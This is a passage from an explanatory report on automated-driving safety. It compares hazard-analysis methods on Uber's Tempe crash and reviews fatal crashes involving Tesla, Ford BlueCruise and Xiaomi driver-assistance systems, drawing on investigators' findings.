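| ADS alerts the operator | 5. The ADS is holding back its brakes in an emergency (H-1) | 6. Nothing is wrong, and repeated false alerts teach the operator to ignore the sound (H-1) | 7. The operator has too little time left to react (H-1) | Not applicable to a brief sound |
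| Operator takes over | 8. The ADS is not responding to a person in the path (H-1) | 9. The operator swerves away from one vehicle towards another (H-1, H-2) | 10. The operator reacts when the car can no longer stop (H-1) | 11. The operator hands back control before the danger has passed (H-1) |
| Uber switches off Volvo's braking | 12. Both systems can command the brakes and nothing ranks them (H-1, H-2) | 13. The ADS cannot do all that Volvo's system did (H-1) | 14. Volvo's system goes off before the ADS has taken control (H-1) | 15. Volvo's system stays off after the ADS has disengaged (H-1) |
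| Supervisors check on an operator | 16. The operator habitually looks away (H-1) | 17. A supervisor's message arrives while the car is moving (H-1) | 18. The check comes after weeks of phone use (H-1) | 19. Checks stop once training is over (H-1) |

Not all of these played a part in Herzberg's death. Entry 9 happened in an earlier crash that the NTSB lists, when an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Uber intended its one-second pause to prevent entry 2, but the pause made entry 3 more likely.

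Entries 12 and 13 are the most instructive pair. They show that, with the car as it stood, it was unsafe either to leave Volvo's braking on or to switch it off. The solution was to make Volvo's braking compatible with Uber's self-driving system, as the two companies did after the crash.

### From unsafe actions to scenarios

The table does not explain why a controller acts unsafely. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller breaks, its decision rule is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. They warn against listing such causes separately, because doing so hides how they combine.

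In the scenario for entry 1, the ADS has a wrong process model. Someone crosses away from a crosswalk while pushing a bicycle, a pram or a shopping trolley. The combined shape fits none of the software's classes well, so its label keeps changing. As in Tempe, the software keeps losing the object's track and predicts that the object will stand still or follow its lane. The ADS keeps its speed because its model predicts that the car's path will stay clear.

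The weaknesses in this scenario compound each other. Away from a crosswalk, the software could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's past movement, but it lost that record whenever it changed the pedestrian's label.

Entries 5 and 8 combine in another scenario. An operator passes a stopped school bus, one of the events Uber wanted operators to record, and looks down to enter it on the tablet. Uber had told operators to do this as soon as possible after the event, if driving conditions allowed. While she looks down, the ADS detects an emergency but suppresses its braking, leaving her to respond. It makes no sound, so she assumes all is well. A stricter phone policy would not have prevented this, because she is not using a phone or breaking any rule.

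STPA also covers commands that are correct but have no effect. Suppose Volvo's braking system stays on and both it and the ADS detect the same pedestrian. The ADS commands gentle braking, Volvo's system commands hard braking, and the brake module follows the gentler command. Leaving Volvo's system on without other changes would have exposed the car to this conflict.

### Constraints for the design

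An analyst can now turn the scenarios into requirements. How early would an alert have to come, for example, if the software is to rely on the operator? From braking tests, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully no later than about two seconds before impact. Earlier that evening Rafaela Vasquez had taken three seconds to take control after an alert. On those figures, the alert would have had to sound

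3 s + 2 s = 5 s

before impact. The radar had first detected Herzberg only 0.6 seconds before that, and the software did not yet predict that anything would enter the car's path. An operator who reacted twice as fast would still have needed the alert 3.5 seconds before impact, when the label was switching between "vehicle" and "other". So an alert at the start of the pause would have complied with a rule that says "alert the operator" and still come too late. The requirement has to fall on the car's own braking.

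The analysis leads to five constraints:

1. The ADS must predict an object's path from all its recorded positions, whatever its label.
2. The ADS must treat crossing as possible wherever people can walk onto the road.
3. If too little time remains for the operator to take over, the ADS must brake at once, even if braking can only soften the impact.
4. Volvo's braking must stay on unless the ADS does at least as well in the same tests.
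5. Uber must detect an inattentive operator while the car is still moving.

Suitable tests for the fourth constraint existed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, had tested the same generation of Volvo's technology on another model, the S90. Travelling at up to 37 mph, the car avoided an adult crossing its path.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers had other methods long before STPA. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with the parts, ask how each one could fail and trace the effect upwards to the whole system. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied it to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and then brakes if the driver does not react. They define three scores for each failure, from 1 to 5, and a risk priority number that is their product:

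risk priority number = severity × probability × detectability

The number runs from 1 to 125. By the usual convention, a high detectability score means that a failure is hard to detect. (The scale that Sulaman and colleagues print runs the other way, which would give priority to the causes that existing controls are most likely to catch.)

Multiplying the scores can rank a deadly problem below a minor one. On the usual scale, a fatal failure that seems very unlikely and easy to detect scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while a minor nuisance that is moderately likely and moderately hard to detect scores 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

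A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the test car's hardware would have covered a dead lidar or a leaking brake line, neither of which contributed to the Tempe crash. A software FMEA also considers incorrect behaviour, so it might have included "label changes while the object is moving" as a failure. Tracing the effects of that failure would have shown that the software dropped the object's history and lost track of its speed.

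A failure mode analysis would probably have missed the suppressed braking, because a one-second pause that follows the specification is not a failure of any part. For Volvo's system, an engineer might have listed "brake module receives conflicting commands" as a failure mode and proposed switching one system off. The analysis could therefore have led to the same decision that removed a layer of protection.

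### Fault trees

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts an undesired event at the top, such as "car hits pedestrian", and repeatedly asks how it could happen. Causes that must occur together meet at an AND gate, and causes that are each sufficient meet at an OR gate. For the test car, the top of the tree is an AND gate with three branches. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply:

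P(collision) = P(ADS fails) × P(operator fails) × P(Volvo's system fails)

Switching off Volvo's system sets the last factor to 1. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the system failed to avoid the pedestrian in 3 of 20 variations, or 15 percent. If that figure held on the road, switching the system off would have made such a collision nearly seven times as likely (1/0.15). The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the true increase was probably smaller. A fault tree still makes the decision to switch the system off hard to overlook.

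The analysis would also probably reveal the suppressed braking, since "the ADS detects the person but does not brake" is an obvious branch to explore. It would reveal the dropped history only if the analyst looked for the causes of "ADS does not recognise pedestrian" instead of just assigning it a probability.

Multiplying the branches' probabilities is the weak part of the analysis, because the branches were not independent. If better software cuts the ADS's failures to a tenth, but the operator, who now has less to correct, looks away 30 percent of the time instead of 10, collisions fall to three tenths of their former number, rather than the one tenth expected if the branches were independent.

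Leveson and Thomas also object that the method wrongly assumes software fails at random. The probability in the tree then mostly describes how often someone the program mishandles crosses the road, which an analyst cannot learn by studying the program.

### The ISO 26262 risk rating

Car makers who follow ISO 26262 rate the hazard a malfunction would create in a given driving situation by its severity (S1 to S3), exposure to the situation (E1 to E4) and controllability, meaning how well the driver or others could still avoid harm (C1 to C3, with C3 the hardest to control). The three ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. The lowest combinations need only ordinary quality management.

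For the test car, the event to rate is a loss of braking at 45 mph with a person in the lane. Severity is S3, since the person may well die. Exposure is less clear. In one place the NTSB writes that operators "routinely" met jaywalkers, which suggests E4, a situation that arises on almost every drive. In another it writes "occasionally", which is closer to E3. With severity at S3, the levels are:

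| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Controllability depends on the operator. C1 means that at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90 percent, and C3 means fewer than that. Someone at Uber who assumed a trained operator with her hands over the wheel might have chosen C1 or C2. Vasquez's habit of looking down suggests C3. Uber could not have known about her habit in advance, but it had already caught other operators using phones. The same car on the same road could therefore be rated anywhere from A to D.

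Even a D rating would not have exposed most of the problem. The rating determines how carefully engineers must guard the braking function against malfunctions, but the software suppressed braking as designed. At most, the rating could have led engineers to ask about Volvo's system, since they often meet a high integrity level by adding a second, independent way to brake.

The next table gives a rough judgement of how each method would have dealt with the three decisions.

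| Method | Dropping the tracking history | Suppressing braking without an alert | Switching off Volvo's braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Yes, if the analyst knows how the prediction works | Yes | Yes |
| FMEA | Perhaps, in a software FMEA | Probably not | Probably not, and might recommend it |
| Fault tree | Only if the analyst goes deep enough | Probably | Yes |
| ISO 26262 rating | No | No | Perhaps |

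### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without faults, asks engineers to sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Applied to the test car, this gives four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | A person crosses between intersections | A person's label keeps changing, and each change discards the track |
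| Not hazardous | A person waits at a crosswalk | Situations nobody has thought of that the software happens to handle |

Developers are supposed to shrink both hazardous areas. For known scenarios, they can improve the design or restrict where and how fast the car drives. They have to search for unknown scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

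Mid-block crossing was clearly one of the known hazardous scenarios, since Uber trained its operators for it. The effect of a changing label is harder to classify. The engineers who wrote the rule knew that a new label erased the object's tracking history, but perhaps nobody had connected this with a person pushing a bicycle. If so, the combination counts as an unknown scenario, even though different people at Uber knew its parts.

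Uber might have found the problem before anyone died by searching its logs for moving objects whose label changed near the car's lane. Its cars had driven the route thousands of times, and the software logged the labels it gave to objects.

### Comparisons of the methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found, at much lower cost. They say it also found many more scenarios, often ones that involved software and in which nothing failed. For some of the evidence, they refer readers to presentations at Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) workshops on the method. Leveson invented the method, so independent comparisons should count for more.

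Sulaman and colleagues provide a less favourable comparison. They performed an FMEA on a collision avoidance system and compared the results with those of an STPA that Sulaman and others had published on the same system in 2014. They concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". The comparison was qualitative and covered a single system, and analysts who already know the results of one method may find it easier to reach them with the other.

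The choice of system may also explain the similarity. The system studied had three controllers, for collisions, brakes and engine torque, all inside the car. Within that boundary, a good software FMEA can find much of what STPA finds. In Tempe, several of the problems were in the interactions between the software, the operator and the company, where FMEA has no component to examine.

Xia, Xi and colleagues (2022), in *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system*, reached a conclusion closer to that of Leveson and Thomas. They studied adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and compared STPA with a combination of older methods, including fault trees and an ISO 26262-style risk assessment. Both approaches produced requirements for avoiding component failures, but STPA also covered interactions between components and mistaken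 human decisions. They still propose using the methods together. That seems sensible for a car like Uber's, since a fault tree can be used to roughly estimate the probability of losing Volvo's braking and STPA cannot.

### How much is hindsight

The analysis of the test car has an obvious weakness, which is that it was made with knowledge of the crash. The five constraints closely match the changes Uber made afterward, which is some reason to suspect that hindsight shaped them. An analyst in 2017 would have had all 19 entries in the table, with several possible causes for each, and no indication of which would kill someone. STPA assumes the worst case and assigns no probabilities, so it would not have ranked them. A busy company might have dealt with false alerts first and never fixed the dropped history.

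This objection applies to some findings more than others. The analyst finds the missing alert by filling in a cell that the method requires them to consider. Uber and Volvo had already discussed the conflict over the brakes, so the analyst did not have to discover it. The dropped history is the most doubtful finding. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to ask whether a controller might ignore correct information, but an analyst who did not already know the answer might have accepted "the software tracks objects."

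A fair test would give the design to analysts who have not heard of the crash. Leveson and Thomas report that some comparisons were done this way, and that only STPA found the cause of the accident. These comparisons are better evidence than any reconstruction of a famous case, though how strong they are depends on how many there were and how many accidents the analysts missed.

### Completeness and the analyst

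Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is right in a narrow sense. A controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof does not show that the analyst has listed every control action or considered every context, and on a public road the possible contexts are open-ended. For example, "a person is moving into the car's path" covers Herzberg only if the analyst also considers what that person might be pushing.

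No other method offers such a proof either, and a safety measure can work without one. Volvo's emergency braking did not depend on Uber's labels or predictions, so it could have helped in scenarios that Uber's engineers had never imagined. This is a good reason to rely on constraints that hold whatever the cause, such as keeping an independent braking system on, rather than on long lists of special cases.

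The result also depends on who does the analysis. An analyst who draws the system's boundary around the car will never ask why Uber removed the second operator. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a tutorial on a newer way of building loss scenarios, Thomas (2024) says readers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Uber had no safety division, so it is unclear who would have done this analysis or had the authority to delay testing because of it. A second, independent team would help, since differences between the two teams' control maps would show where each had made an assumption.

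### Constraints for learned perception

STPA turns unsafe actions into rules, and these are hard to write for software that learns from examples. Nobody can check the rule "the ADS must recognise every pedestrian", because nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like. A statistical rule, such as "detect 99.9 percent of pedestrians at 60 metres in the dark", can be tested, but the result holds only for people like those in the test. A test set without anyone pushing a bicycle would not have shown whether the ADS could recognise Herzberg, who was pushing one.

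Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by constraining what the car does with an uncertain label. The first constraint above requires the software to keep an object's recorded positions however it classifies the object. The software can meet this constraint even when the label is wrong, and engineers can test it by changing the labels on recorded drives and checking that the predicted path stays the same. In Tempe, the lidar had been measuring Herzberg's position for more than five seconds before the impact.

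This does not help if the sensors or the network miss the person altogether, because there are then no positions to keep. It can also cause needless braking, since a car that brakes for every unidentified object drifting towards its lane will brake for plastic bags. Someone has to decide how much evidence of movement is enough to brake. STPA can show that this decision is needed, but not what the threshold should be.

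## Deaths in cars with driver assistance: Tesla and Ford, 2016 to 2026

Uber had trained Rafaela Vasquez, banned phone use and pointed a camera at her, and she still looked away from the road. Drivers using driver assistance in their own cars must also supervise a system that usually works, but no employer checks on them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls in the United States. Over ten years, it opened 46 special investigations into crashes of Teslas with driver-assistance or self-driving features in use. At least one person died in more than a dozen of those crashes, according to the Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe after a Tesla slams* (2026).

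Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set gap to a slower vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. When both are on, Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road the whole time.

### Two crashes under crossing lorries

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was travelling in a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across his lanes. His car went under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof, and he died. On 1 March 2019, a lorry pulled out of a farm driveway in Delray Beach, Florida, without stopping at the stop sign. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot went under its trailer in the same way, and the Tesla's driver died.

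The Williston figures below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), and the Delray Beach figures from the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (speed limit) | 74 mph (65 mph) | 69 mph (55 mph) |
| Autosteer on before impact | About 6 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
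| Last recorded action by the driver | Raised the set speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact | Switched on Autosteer, 9.9 seconds before impact |
| Delay before the first hands-off alert | 1 to 5 minutes | About 25 seconds |
| Collision warning or automatic braking | None | None |
| Braking or steering by the driver | None | None |

The Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip. While it was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. Seven times it displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel, and it followed the message with a chime six times. The matching counts suggest that he touched the wheel mainly to stop the warnings.

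He and the lorry driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. At 74 mph, a car whose driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 144 metres, less than half of the 345 metres over which the lorry could have been visible. The lorry blocked the lane for only part of that time, so the actual margin was smaller, but the NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

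The Delray Beach driver had switched on Autosteer less than ten seconds before he died. About two seconds later, the car stopped detecting any force from his hands on the wheel. At 69 mph, the first alert would have come after 25 seconds without such force, 17 seconds after the impact. This driver seems to have left the car to watch the road almost at once, whereas Vasquez's attention in Tempe had declined over dozens of laps. He had owned the car for about three months and drove that road every day, so he may have already formed the habit. The NTSB inferred that he was inattentive because the car detected no force on the wheel and he took no evasive action. His wife said he had been vigilant when she rode with him on Autopilot.

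In both crashes the lorry driver failed to yield, and the NTSB listed that first in its statements of probable cause. It then listed the car driver's overreliance on automation and an Autopilot design that allowed him to disengage from driving.

### What the cars could not detect

Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane. It told the NTSB that these systems were not meant to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. The Model 3 would brake by itself only if its camera and radar both detected something in the way. This rule reduces false alarms, but it also prevents automatic braking if either sensor misses the obstacle.

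At Williston, the car's records contain no sign that it detected the trailer as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. At Delray Beach, the camera software detected the lorry only intermittently, and its detections never matched the radar's. Because neither car registered a vehicle ahead, the cruise control in both held the set speed until impact.

Other manufacturers' systems had the same limit. NHTSA asked several companies about the emergency braking in their cars up to the 2016 model year, and none had designed it to brake for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, neither a Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. Under ISO 21448, the missing response was an insufficiency of specification, and a lorry across the road was the triggering condition.

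### Why the hazard recurred

Tesla, NHTSA and the NTSB all knew about this limit well before the Delray Beach crash. NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation after the Williston crash, covering 43,781 cars, and closed it in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Its engineers checked whether the emergency braking worked as designed. The NTSB later objected that NHTSA had not examined how often drivers misused Autopilot, whether the hands-off alerts kept them attentive, or what would happen if they kept using it on unsuitable roads.

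In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their systems to the conditions the systems were designed for, and find a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention. The other five replied with their plans. Tesla had still not officially replied when the NTSB finished its Delray Beach report in 2020.

In September 2016, a Tesla software update cut the longest delay before an alert at highway speed from five minutes to three, and locked drivers out of Autosteer after three warnings. By 2019 the delay depended on speed and was much shorter. Even with these changes, drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic.

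At the time of the Williston crash, Tesla's software already used map data to classify roads as "preferred" or not. It capped the car's speed at 5 mph above the limit on undivided roads but allowed up to 90 mph on preferred roads. The highway near Williston counted as preferred because it had a central median. The owner's manual was stricter, saying that Autosteer was for highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The Williston highway did not meet that standard, and neither did the one in Delray Beach, which had 34 side roads and driveways joining it within five miles.

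The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to develop a way of checking that manufacturers restricted their systems. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so but would act if it found a trend of defects. The NTSB later argued that the Delray Beach death might not have happened if NHTSA had followed the recommendation. That seems fair, because although the lorry would still have pulled out, the car's driver would have had to steer for himself and could not have ignored the road for long without leaving it.

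### Steering into a road divider

On 23 March 2018, five days after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The 38-year-old driver died in hospital. The barrier divided a freeway from a left-hand exit, and in front of it lay a long paved triangle between two white lines. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds:

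1. At 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer turned the wheel to the left, towards the triangle. It detected no force from the driver's hands, then or later.
2. At 3.9 seconds, the car was fully inside the triangle. The cruise control no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph.
3. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph, with no collision warning and no braking.

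The NTSB attributed the steering to limits in the software that processed the camera images. The right-hand line of the triangle had faded, the left-hand line was clearer, and the software briefly stopped predicting where the lane ran. An unmarked strip of road between two white lines can also look like a lane.

The car accelerated because it followed a sensible rule, which was to return to the set speed when the road ahead was clear. The steering error had moved it out from behind the vehicle it was following, so the road seemed clear. The resulting acceleration increased the car's kinetic energy by about 30 percent before it reached the barrier. Two months earlier, in Culver City, California, a Model S on Autopilot was following a car that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla then accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. The Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

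The Mountain View driver knew about the fault. Four days before his death he had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median again. Investigators searched 15 days of his commuting data and found two occasions when Autosteer had turned left in what appeared to be the same area. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds. The software's failure was therefore intermittent, which may be why he kept using Autopilot there. (Tesla had released an update to the camera software nine days before the crash. It tried 13 times to send it to this car, but the connection was too poor. Nobody has shown that the update would have prevented the crash.)

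On the day he died, he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. When the car began to accelerate, he had a little under two seconds to start braking at 7 m/s² and still stop before the barrier. A metal cushion at the end of the barrier should have absorbed the impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not repaired it. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived with a working cushion.

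Other carmakers' systems also made lane-keeping errors. The American Automobile Association tested systems from Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla and Volvo, and found that most could not keep the car in its lane on curved stretches of freeway.

### Who decides where the system may drive

The NTSB's main complaint across these crashes was that Tesla knew what conditions it had designed Autopilot for but let drivers use it in others. Tesla answered that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that Autopilot is safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stays attentive.

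Tesla's Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features. Before using Autosteer for the first time, drivers had to accept a notice that told them to keep their hands on the wheel and described suitable roads, which did not include roads with crossing traffic. A reminder about keeping their hands on the wheel appeared every time they switched Autopilot on.

A Level 2 driver is responsible for watching the road, as Tesla says, but the SAE International standard that Tesla cited also lists a Level 2 system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in, as limited. Tesla's safety claim also depends on the driver staying attentive, and people are bad at this when they supervise automation. The NTSB called Autopilot "a system designed to fail" because Tesla could foresee how drivers would misuse it. Under NHTSA's 2016 guidance, a system like Autopilot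 may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not allow for foreseeable inattention.

However, a road restriction takes the feature away from careful drivers as well as careless ones, and the NTSB did not compare how often people crash on such roads with and without Autopilot. The restriction would also have prevented only some of these deaths. It would have switched Autopilot off on both Florida highways, but the road in Mountain View was a freeway with ramps, the type of road for which Tesla intended Autosteer. Only a much finer rule, based on details such as faded lines or a confusing exit, would have excluded it. On roads that suit the system, safety still depends on keeping the driver attentive.

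### How cars monitor their drivers

The Teslas in these crashes checked whether the driver was paying attention by using a sensor to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering column. Even the weight of a resting hand usually produced a little torque, and the software treated it as a sign that the driver was holding the wheel. If the sensor detected none for long enough, the car displayed a message and then sounded chimes. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed to a stop in its lane.

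The sensor detects hands on the wheel but not whether the driver is watching the road, so a driver can hold the wheel and watch a film. It can also miss a light touch, so very quick alerts are impractical because they would often interrupt people who were driving properly.

A hands-on-wheel check is nearly useless against a sudden hazard if it waits too long to alert the driver. In the Mountain View crash, Tesla's software let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes in some conditions. It gave no alert in the last 15 minutes of the trip, although the driver repeatedly let go of the wheel for more than ten seconds. NHTSA has found that in most crashes, the driver has less than three seconds to notice the danger and react.

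European rules require a visual warning no later than 15 seconds after the driver's hands leave the wheel, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars there comply. This rule would not have helped in two of the three fatal crashes, because the driver's hands had been off the wheel for only 7.7 seconds in Delray Beach and about six in Mountain View.

An NHTSA study from 2015, which the NTSB cites, tested much shorter delays. Drivers were more attentive when a prompt came after two seconds of disengagement than when it came after seven. When the car unexpectedly changed lanes, alerts that engaged two senses, such as a light with a sound, were better at getting drivers to take back control. In Delray Beach, a two-second prompt would have come 5.7 seconds before impact, before the lorry began to cross, though the driver might not have looked up. The study measured attentiveness and responses, not crashes,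 so it does not show how many deaths such alerts would prevent.

Cameras make short delays before an alert more practical because they detect where the driver is facing. General Motors' Super Cruise uses a small camera on top of the steering column and infrared light to track the driver's head. Tesla later began using its cabin camera too. But a driver can face the road while drunk or thinking about something else, and can look away briefly without setting off an alert.

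### Ford's hands-free system

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera monitors them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in early 2024 in which drivers using BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. Both were driving 2022 Mustang Mach-Es, and the crashes killed three people outside the Fords. According to Collision Repair Mag, investigators found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact.

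In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, the Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 at night, killing the Honda's driver. A witness told the NTSB that she had changed lanes to avoid the same car moments earlier.

In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in a work zone on Interstate 95 and killed their drivers. The NTSB attributed the crash to the Ford driver's impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It said the driver was distracted because of overreliance on BlueCruise. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

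The Philadelphia driver was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, which made the car's braking distance about two and a half times as long as it would have been at the limit. The NTSB listed Ford's design as a contributing factor because BlueCruise allowed such speeds even in a work zone. Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously and pointed out that one of the drivers had been drunk, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

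The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes, although a drunk driver speeding through a work zone might well have crashed in any car. The San Antonio crash is harder to blame on the driver alone. Both crashes happened on interstates, where all traffic enters and leaves by ramps, so the road restriction that the NTSB wanted from Tesla would not have prevented either. Both cars also had a camera monitoring the driver. A camera and a suitable road are therefore not enough to prevent fatal crashes, though two crashes are too few to show whether cameras work better than torque sensors. The NTSB asked Ford to make BlueCruise better at keeping drivers attentive and at limiting speed. It also asked the federal government for performance standards covering every manufacturer.

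### The recall and the Benavides verdict

By then NHTSA had moved closer to the NTSB's view of Autopilot. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the agency concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with the analysis but carried out the recall through a software update. It made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from limited-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer on roads other than limited-access highways.

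In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. It also questioned why owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and why drivers could easily reverse it. Inattentive drivers, who most needed the safeguard, could therefore switch that part off.

The courts dealt with the same dispute over a crash that happened in Key Largo, Florida, eight weeks after the one in Delray Beach. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

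Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted looking for the phone. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had led them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

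The jury could accept nearly everything Tesla said about McGee and still hold the company partly liable, because whether Tesla should have planned for his negligence was a separate question. In the Tempe case, only the operator faced a criminal penalty. But prosecutors need much stronger proof than plaintiffs in a civil case, and one jury's division of blame does not bind later juries.

### Full Self-Driving in 2026

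Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) changes lanes, makes turns and handles traffic lights in addition to what Autopilot does, but it is still a Level 2 system. Regulators and car experts complained that the name was misleading, and Tesla now calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

NHTSA has two main investigations of FSD. It began the first in 2024, after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. According to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the agency upgraded this investigation in spring 2026 to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. NHTSA opened the second in autumn 2025 over 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or crossing into oncoming traffic. More than a dozen of these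 incidents led to crashes or fires, and nearly two dozen people were injured. The agency is also looking into why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes as promptly as the rules require.

Two deaths in 2026 show why a driver's account of what the car was doing needs checking. On 19 June, a Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that he had been using the self-driving software, and the first news reports described the crash that way.

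Less than four weeks later, the NTSB reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the software. According to the Associated Press, this suggests that FSD was not to blame. The finding does not explain why he pressed the pedal. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator in Key Largo, but the argument there was about a driver who trusted Autopilot to handle the road while he looked for his phone. Nothing similar has emerged about the driver in Katy.

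On 22 October, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man trying to cross Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 a.m. The 26-year-old driver said FSD was on. Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, reports that the California Highway Patrol reviewed the car's dashcam video and found that the car had braked and steered left to avoid the man, and was doing 70 mph when it hit him. At least one other vehicle then hit him.

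It is unclear from the published account whether the driver or the software braked. If the software braked, FSD detected a pedestrian on a freeway, but too late to avoid him. If the driver braked, he was watching the road, and the software may have missed the pedestrian. At 70 mph a car needs about 70 metres to stop even after the brakes take full hold, so an attentive human driving without FSD might also have hit someone crossing in the dark. Teslas record whether the driver presses the brake pedal, so this data could settle the question in Vallejo, as accelerator data did in Katy.

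## The Xiaomi SU7 motorway crash in Anhui, 2025

The driver's account of the Katy crash was corrected within weeks using data from the car. For the 2025 crash in Anhui, China, nearly all the public evidence about the last seconds is Xiaomi's own summary of the car's data.

On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students were travelling along the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway near Tongling in an SU7, the first car from the smartphone maker Xiaomi. The driver had switched on Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which follows a navigation route along the motorway. NOA is a Level 2 system, so she still had to watch the road. Roadworks blocked the road ahead, and a diversion led traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and all three students died.

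### Xiaomi's timeline

Xiaomi gave the car's data to the police on 31 March and published a summary the next day. Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident* reproduces it:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA on, at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
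| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

Most news reports give the impact speed as 97 km/h (60 mph), but Xiaomi said only that this was the last speed the system could confirm before the collision.

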